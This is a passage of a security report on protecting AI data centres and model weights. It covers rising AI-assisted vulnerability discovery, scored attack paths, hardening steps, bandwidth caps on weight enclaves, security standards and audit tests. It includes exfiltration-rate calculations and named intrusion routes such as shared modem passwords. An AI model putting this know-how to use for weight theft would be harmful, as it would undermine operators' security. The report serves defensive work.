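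The number of flaws publicly recorded in a year has more than doubled. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) still cited a forecast of about 66,000 for the whole year. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people using AI to search for flaws.

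Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period. Its November figure was about the same. VulnCheck's share has fallen from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and 1.9% in the first half of 2025.

Even if attackers use a steady share of flaws, the number they use grows as more are published. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its exploited list in 2025. If attackers also used 1.4% of the first 100,000 flaws of 2026, that would be about 1,400, nearly 60% more than in 2025. So far the growth looks smaller, as the 495 exploited flaws counted in half a year are 10% more than in the previous six months, while newly published flaws rose by 45%. But attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, so the count for 2026 isn't complete.

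Google Threat Intelligence Group recorded a sharper rise. Its *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Greig (2026) reports that the group counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025. At that rate, the 2026 total would be about two-thirds higher than 2025's. Google's totals are much smaller than VulnCheck's, so the two evidently count different sets of flaws.

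Google attributes the rise mainly to attackers turning patched flaws into working attacks more quickly, and less to new zero-days. An attacker can use AI to compare the old and new versions of a program and find what the update fixed. This makes delaying an update more dangerous than it used to be.

The evidence on how quickly attackers exploit flaws is mixed. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the share of these flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. Kutscher reports that exploitation began a mean of about seven days before the patch. That figure comes from different data and is measured from the patch rather than from publication, and a few long-running secret attacks can lower a mean substantially.

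Of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's breakdown, attackers were using 191 (39%) within 31 days of publication. The first evidence of attacks on the other 304 appeared later. An operator that installed every available fix within a month would have been ahead of the known attacks on most of those 304, but late for the 191.

Flaws found with AI don't seem unusually dangerous so far. VulnCheck could attribute 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. It concludes that the danger has been real but modest, and overhyped. That conclusion may already be out of date, because its data stop at the end of June and, by Google's count, disclosures did not pass 10,000 a month until July and August.

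For the five paths, cheaper discovery makes software flaws easier to use and changes little for stolen logins or altered parts. Suppose the ease score rises by one point, up to the limit of 5, for the gateway, the controller and the building-system flaw. The new totals would be:

| Path | Criminal group before | Criminal group after | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN gateway | 720 | 900 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
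| Management controller | 576 | 768 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Support login | 600 | 600 | 500 | 500 |
| Building-system flaw | 144 | 192 | 256 | 320 |
| Implanted part | 80 | 80 | 600 | 600 |

The controller moves above the support login in the criminal group's ranking, while the state's ranking stays the same. A state could already pay specialists to search firmware for flaws, so AI adds more to what the criminals can do. Moore's AI-assisted search of controller firmware suggests that the extra point is fair for controllers. The point is more speculative for building equipment, though old protocols and slow updates leave plenty of flaws to find.

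The national totals can also mislead about which flaws matter at a particular site. A third of the flaws on VulnCheck's exploited list for the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, mostly WordPress plugins, which an AI data centre has little reason to run near its models. Attackers continued to target network edge devices heavily. Another 28 flaws on the list were in AI products, including Ray, which spreads AI work across many machines, and MLflow, which keeps track of models. In decoy systems running Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, VulnCheck watched intruders steal login details, install software to mine cryptocurrency and try to move to other machines. An operator that leaves such a tool open to the internet has a sixth path to score, which may start on the same network as the accelerators.

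## Closing the worst paths and checking the result

The order of repair work can differ from the ranking of attack paths, because one change may close several paths and some repairs depend on others. The order below suits most sites. The last column refers to the five weaknesses scored in the previous section.

| Step | Reason for its place | Example paths it narrows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove connections that nobody needs | Takes hours or days, needs no vendor and leaves less to protect in every later step | Management controller |
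| 2. Isolate the management network | An intruder there can control every server, and the company can do most of the work itself | Management controller, VPN gateway |
| 3. Make outside access temporary and recorded | Needs other firms' agreement, and works best once step 2 has left a single entrance | Support login, building-system flaw |
| 4. Patch or replace exposed devices | Depends on vendors' fixes and on downtime; the earlier steps shorten the urgent list | VPN gateway, management controller, building-system flaw |
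| 5. Cap outbound data and isolate the machines that hold weights | Needs new equipment and new working habits, and fails if an unmapped exit remains | Theft over the network by any path |

This order applies to planned work. If attackers are already using a flaw, staff should install the fix or disconnect the device the same day. They should not wait until step 4 to deal with the example site's VPN gateway, whose flaw has been public for a month.

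### Removing connections

Removing a connection closes every path that uses it, including paths that depend on flaws nobody has found yet. Staff can start with links that have carried no recent traffic. If they block a link with a firewall rule before pulling the cable, they can restore the connection in seconds when something breaks. Before pulling the cable, they should wait longer than the interval between runs of the site's least frequent routine job, because a link that carries only a quarterly generator report could look unused in 30 days of logs.

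This step doesn't slow the accelerators. Staff usually lose some convenience, such as the single screen of temperatures in the earlier example, and occasionally spend an hour on repairs when a forgotten link turns out to be needed.

Removed links tend to come back. A technician might plug in a spare cable during a night repair, or an administrator might open a firewall rule for one afternoon and forget to remove it. These links don't break anything, so nobody complains. Temporary rules should expire automatically, and software should compare each day's connections with the approved map.

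### Isolating the management network

Isolating the management network takes several changes:

- Give it its own switches, with no route to the internet, office or building networks.
- Put every management controller on its dedicated port and turn off port sharing.
- Set the switches so that a controller can exchange traffic with the management servers but not with other controllers.
- Leave one entrance, through jump servers that require a hardware key.
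- Check administrators' logins against a separate system from the one the office uses.

The rule against traffic between controllers removes the most arrows from the map. The open network of 1,000 controllers described earlier has 999,000 arrows. If controllers can exchange traffic only with two management servers, 4,000 remain. Those two servers then need the strongest protection on the site, because they can still reach every controller.

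With a separate management network, every server needs a second cable and switch port, and each login takes a little longer. The more serious drawback is that recovery can be slower in an emergency. In October 2021, a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet, and the company's separate management network failed too. Engineers had to go to the sites, where physical security slowed them down. The outage lasted about six hours. An operator therefore needs an emergency login that works when everything else is down, an alarm that sounds whenever someone uses it, and regular practice in using it.

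An isolated network can have correct firewall rules and still let an intruder in. If it checks passwords against the office directory, an intruder who controls the directory can log in as an administrator. Backup and monitoring programs are another common weakness, because they often connect to both the isolated network and the office network. Staff can check the isolation by repeating the earlier controller scan from every other network on the site, and no controller should respond.

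### Giving vendors temporary access

With temporary access, a vendor's engineer asks to use one device, an employee approves the request for a few hours, and the login then expires. A separate system records the session. If a chiller's maker needs twelve four-hour sessions a year, a thief could use a temporary login during only 48 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 0.5% of the time, while a permanent login would work at any hour. Temporary access offers little protection if the intruder already controls the engineer's laptop and waits for a session to start.

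Repairs take longer when an on-call employee has to approve them at night. A short wait should be acceptable, because automatic controls already have to handle the first minutes in a hall that can overheat within seconds. Some makers also want continuous readings from their equipment, which the operator can send over a link that carries no commands back.

The approvals can become meaningless without anyone noticing. An employee who receives 40 requests a day may approve them all, and the recordings may go unwatched. The company can test approvers by adding a few requests they should refuse, such as one for a device with no reported fault. Staff also need to remove the old permanent accounts on the devices, or vendors can keep using those accounts.

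The support login in the example needs a different change because it belongs to the AI company, not a vendor. The landlord should phone a known number before its technicians remove a drive.

### Updating and replacing devices

Updates stop attacks that use known flaws. The operator should first update devices that outsiders can reach, then the management servers and controllers, then equipment that an intruder could reach only after breaking into something else. If the maker no longer supplies fixes for a device, the operator should replace it. Until the replacement arrives, a firewall can limit the old device to communicating with the one management server that needs it.

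The direct cost of installing an update can be modest. Suppose a site has 12,500 servers with eight accelerators each, and an update takes each server out of service for half an hour. The site loses 50,000 accelerator-hours, worth $100,000 at an assumed $2 per accelerator-hour. Scheduling is harder, because stopping one server can halt a training run. Operators can reduce the disruption by keeping tested updates ready and installing them when a hardware failure stops the run.

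Update software may report that it has sent a file when the device hasn't restarted and is still running the old version. A scan after each round of updates finds these devices. Spare motherboards can also bring outdated firmware back into the racks unless staff check them in the spare-parts store first.

### Weight enclaves and outbound limits

A company has to find every copy of its model weights before limiting how they can leave, because a limit on the data centre's connection doesn't protect copies kept elsewhere. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, said that AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

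A company can begin by moving the weights to as few machines as possible, sending all of those machines' outbound traffic through one gateway and giving each machine a monthly data allowance. Guo and Tomlinson also say some high-security sites can limit gateway speed in both directions.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes much further. In its design, the main network has no connection to any outside network, and the weight enclaves described earlier are also isolated from the rest of that network. Machines in an enclave run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, and researchers can't write and run code interactively there.

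A hardware speed limit on each enclave's outbound connection is the last defence. It works even if an intruder has taken over the machines inside and nobody has noticed. Thiergart and colleagues leave the figure to each company, which can calculate it from the size of the model:

maximum speed = size of the weights in bits ÷ shortest acceptable time for a theft

To make stealing a 2-terabyte model take at least five years, the limit would have to be about 100 kilobits per second. A thief who rounded each weight to half a byte would need only 15 months, so a careful company would calculate the limit from the smallest copy worth stealing. The limit does not usefully protect encryption keys or the small set of changes made when fine-tuning a public model.

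Such a slow connection also limits how much text users can get from the model. A token takes about four bytes, or 32 bits, so the connection can carry about 3,100 tokens a second, enough for around 60 conversations at 50 tokens a second each. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning before the answer leaves the enclave. If reasoning made up nine-tenths of the text, removing it would let the connection serve ten times as many conversations.

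A public service with a million conversations at once would need 1.6 gigabits per second. At that speed, an attacker could copy out the whole 2-terabyte model in under three hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it, and that companies need other controls if it isn't. Their main example is a company close to automating AI research that gets more value from using its best model internally than from serving customers. The enclave described in the draft is impractical for a company that sells access to its best model.

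RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a separate kind of SL5 site that runs only finished models. These sites would use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. RAND says operators could build them today with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials, because limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use.

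The limit also conflicts sharply with training across several sites. In the example, a full set of gradients is as large as the model and would take five years to leave the enclave. Compressing the gradients a thousandfold would cut that to about 44 hours, which is still far too slow for ordinary training. Better compression would also weaken the protection, because an attacker could reconstruct the model from an early checkpoint and a complete record of the later updates. A connection fast enough for training may therefore let an attacker steal the model.

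A cap on the speed of outgoing data can fail without any visible fault. Ten connections with the same limit give a thief ten times the speed, so the company has to cap their combined speed. An engineer may install a faster connection to meet a deadline and leave it in place afterwards. The developer may also release a smaller model that performs as well as the old one, which makes the original limit too high because a smaller model takes less time to copy. Thiergart and colleagues call for regular exfiltration tests, in which staff try to get data out, but let each company decide how often to run them.

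### Whether companies will adopt these measures

The main objection to the SL5 measures is that no company will accept them while its competitors work without them. Isolated networks slow researchers, enclaves can't serve the public on a large scale, and the rule on training sites could leave expensive accelerators unused. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) also warns that stronger security could cost AI companies heavily.

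The record so far supports the objection. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times cited security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). That level should stop criminal groups but not skilled government hackers. Both companies were therefore at least two levels short of SL5 more than two years after RAND published the scale.

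The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, but doesn't expect them to put every SL5 measure into operation now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the range as three to six months. The institute also thinks that, on the current course, SL5 will probably arrive after AI can automate AI research.

A company can change a firewall rule in a day, but new chip features, shielded rooms and a vetted workforce take years. Thiergart and colleagues therefore limited their first draft to requirements with long lead times. A company that starts only when it needs SL5 will be delayed while others build the parts.

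Whether it is worth building those parts early depends on how likely the company is to need them. Suppose shielding and separate cable routes add $200 million to a new site, and adding them later would cost $2 billion in construction and lost computing time. Ignoring interest, the early spending is worthwhile if the chance of needing them exceeds 10%. A company can replace these invented figures with its own.

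This reply addresses the cost of building better than the difficulty of using what the company has built. Managers may keep postponing the switch because rivals haven't made it. Staff who have never worked under the stricter rules may also need longer than six months to learn them. A company could test the promise by running one small team in an enclave for a month each year.

The objection is much weaker against steps 1 to 4, which take days of work and cause some delay to repairs. A company that says SL5 is unrealistic still has no good reason to leave a management controller reachable from the internet.

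For new sites, the bigger savings may come from the design. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) contrast two approaches to protecting an AI data centre from a state: using the losses the owner wants to prevent to guide the design, or starting with threats and adding technical controls. Owners who take the first approach can decide, before building a hall, how many connections, deliveries and people it needs.

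### What the available standards cover

An assessor looking for a standard to check a site against has four main documents to consider.

| Document | What it covers | What it omits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft SP 800-239 | Threats and basic recommendations for the computing environment | Perimeter, building, power and cooling, detailed supply-chain and staff measures, pass-or-fail requirements | First draft, voluntary |
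| SL5 draft, version 0.1 | Slow-to-build defences against the most capable states: buildings, chips, networks, staff and suppliers | Most ordinary security controls, figures for outbound limits, defences specific to misaligned AI | Preliminary draft, voluntary |
| RAND's SL3 standard | Presumably protection against criminal groups and insiders, as in RAND's definition of SL3 | Cannot be judged without a public text | Presented in July 2026, not binding |
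| Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis | Where general security standards fall short for AI training | Running models for users, shared and rented sites, requirements of its own | Research paper, advice only |

By early December, more than two months after the comment period closed, NIST had not published a revision of the draft by Guo and Tomlinson. The draft is meant to prepare for later guidelines, so an operator can use it as a list of topics but can't strictly comply with it.

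The SL3 standard might suit more companies than the SL5 draft, since the leading developers have nearly reached the level it requires. The programme of a July workshop (NIST, 2026) listed a talk on the SL3 standard by RAND's Jair Aguirre and another on NIST's own framework for an AI data centre standard. RAND had not published the text of the SL3 standard by early December, so outside assessors can't yet use it.

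The Foundation for American Innovation examined the general standards behind many companies' security certificates and audit reports, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2. It found them sound for the environments they were written for, but not designed for AI training. For example, they don't adequately cover checkpoints. The foundation recommends starting with the strictest set of controls in SP 800-53, NIST's general security catalogue, and adding what AI sites need. The SL5 draft also builds on SP 800-53, so an operator that begins there can add stricter requirements later without starting again.

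These documents cover power and cooling the least. NIST has left them to a separate project, and Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled how far protected areas may share these systems. Until NIST publishes the results of that project, assessors can use its general guide to operational technology, SP 800-82, and their own tests.

None of the four documents is binding by itself, but a customer can make any published one binding by putting it in a contract. Some laws do apply. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum level of protection. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, says how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "adequate" cybersecurity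 for the models and their physical infrastructure. Neither law specifies which tests a management network must pass.

Other official guidance is also voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions without being instructed to. Its definition of these incidents excludes actions directed by an attacker, so it complements the documents in the table. Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026) offer help with choosing safeguards in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, but say that the guide isn't a substitute for a compliance framework.

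Governments could go further. IAPS recommends developing a standard in phases, starting with current best practice. RAND has described several ways to enforce such standards, including government rules for high-risk developers, approval for federal use and certification by an industry group. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit group, called for the United States to designate AI a critical infrastructure sector. This would give companies access to federal threat intelligence and other help, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026). The designation alone would not require them to isolate a network.

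A phased standard seems most practical. Regulators could soon require steps 1 to 4, which any competent operator can carry out, and reserve SL5 requirements for the few sites that hold the most dangerous models.

### The evidence to demand

A written policy shows only what the operator intends to do, so an assessor should ask for raw records, choose the samples and watch the tests. Guo and Tomlinson point out that traditional audits cover a single moment, while AI systems change constantly, and they call for automatic logging and continuous checks.

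The operator's device inventory should match the traffic on its network. To check this, the operator exports the inventory and a list of every hardware address its switches have recorded in the past few months. Suppose the inventory has 31,400 addresses, the switches have recorded 31,520, and 31,310 appear in both. The 210 addresses missing from the inventory could belong to forgotten devices or an intruder's equipment. The 90 that appear only in the inventory may belong to devices that are switched off, stolen or connected somewhere the operator isn't monitoring. Staff should explain all 300, and the assessor should physically locate some of the devices. A cellular modem may appear on neither list, so the assessor still has to open cabinets to look for one.

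The operator should produce **a live list of outside accounts** while the assessor watches, since a list prepared earlier may leave out accounts that staff deleted for the audit and will restore afterwards. Each account needs a named person, an employer, an expiry date and a date of last use. The assessor then asks a few contractors who still works for them and compares the answers with the list. The list should include accounts stored on devices and the digital keys that let outside software connect.

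In a **timed revocation test**, someone with real outside access keeps using it while the operator tries to cut it off. The clock starts when the employer reports the person's departure and stops when every badge, login, key and open session has failed.

**Firmware measurements.** The operator should compare every server's firmware with the supplier's fingerprints, and the assessor should pick some servers at random to have their chips read separately. If 300 random servers all pass, the assessor can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of the site's servers would fail, which still allows up to 125 bad servers on a site with 12,500. Thiergart and colleagues also want companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery. Each accelerator tested should block the server from its protected memory, produce valid attestation and reject unsigned firmware.

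In an **independent attack exercise**, outside specialists try to reach a harmless file stored beside the model's weights and copy it out. They should make separate attempts from an office laptop, a vendor's login and a model server, because an exercise that starts only from the internet may never test the inner defences. The security team on duty shouldn't know the date, but a senior manager must be able to stop the exercise. The specialists should test dangerous commands to power and cooling equipment on spare units.

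A failed test attack is limited evidence of safety, because real attackers may put in far more work. Five specialists working for three weeks put in 15 person-weeks, while RAND's OC4 operation, with a hundred people working for a year, amounts to about 5,200 person-weeks. The assessor should read the specialists' full report, including which systems they had to leave alone, and ask for proof that staff have fixed the problems the specialists found.

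### An audit that passes and a test that fails

Suppose an operator promises to cut off contractors' access within an hour of hearing that they have left. An auditor selects 25 contractors who left during the year. The login system shows that staff disabled all 25 accounts in time, so the operator passes.

An assessor then runs a revocation test with a willing engineer from the cooling firm and a spare coolant distribution unit.

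| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The engineer logs in through the vendor gateway and opens a session on the unit |
| 10:04 | The cooling firm reports, as arranged, that the engineer has left |
| 10:19 | The operator disables the engineer's account and badge |
| 10:20 | The badge fails at the door, and a second login attempt fails |
| 10:30 | The open session still accepts a command to change the pump speed |
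| 18:00 | The gateway ends the session at its eight-hour limit |
| 18:10 | The engineer gets back in through the unit's cellular modem, using a password that the installers share |

The operator disabled the account 15 minutes after the report, well within the time it had promised. But the gateway checks accounts only when a session begins, so the engineer kept control of the unit for another 7 hours and 41 minutes. The auditor had taken the sample from the login system, which included neither the modem nor the shared password, and so could not have found them.

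To fix this, the operator has to remove the modem, replace the shared password and make the gateway close open sessions when staff disable an account. It should also check whether other equipment the firm installed uses the same password. The assessor then repeats the whole test on a different device. Until the operator passes, the assessor should record that the operator has no working limit on how long a former contractor can keep access.
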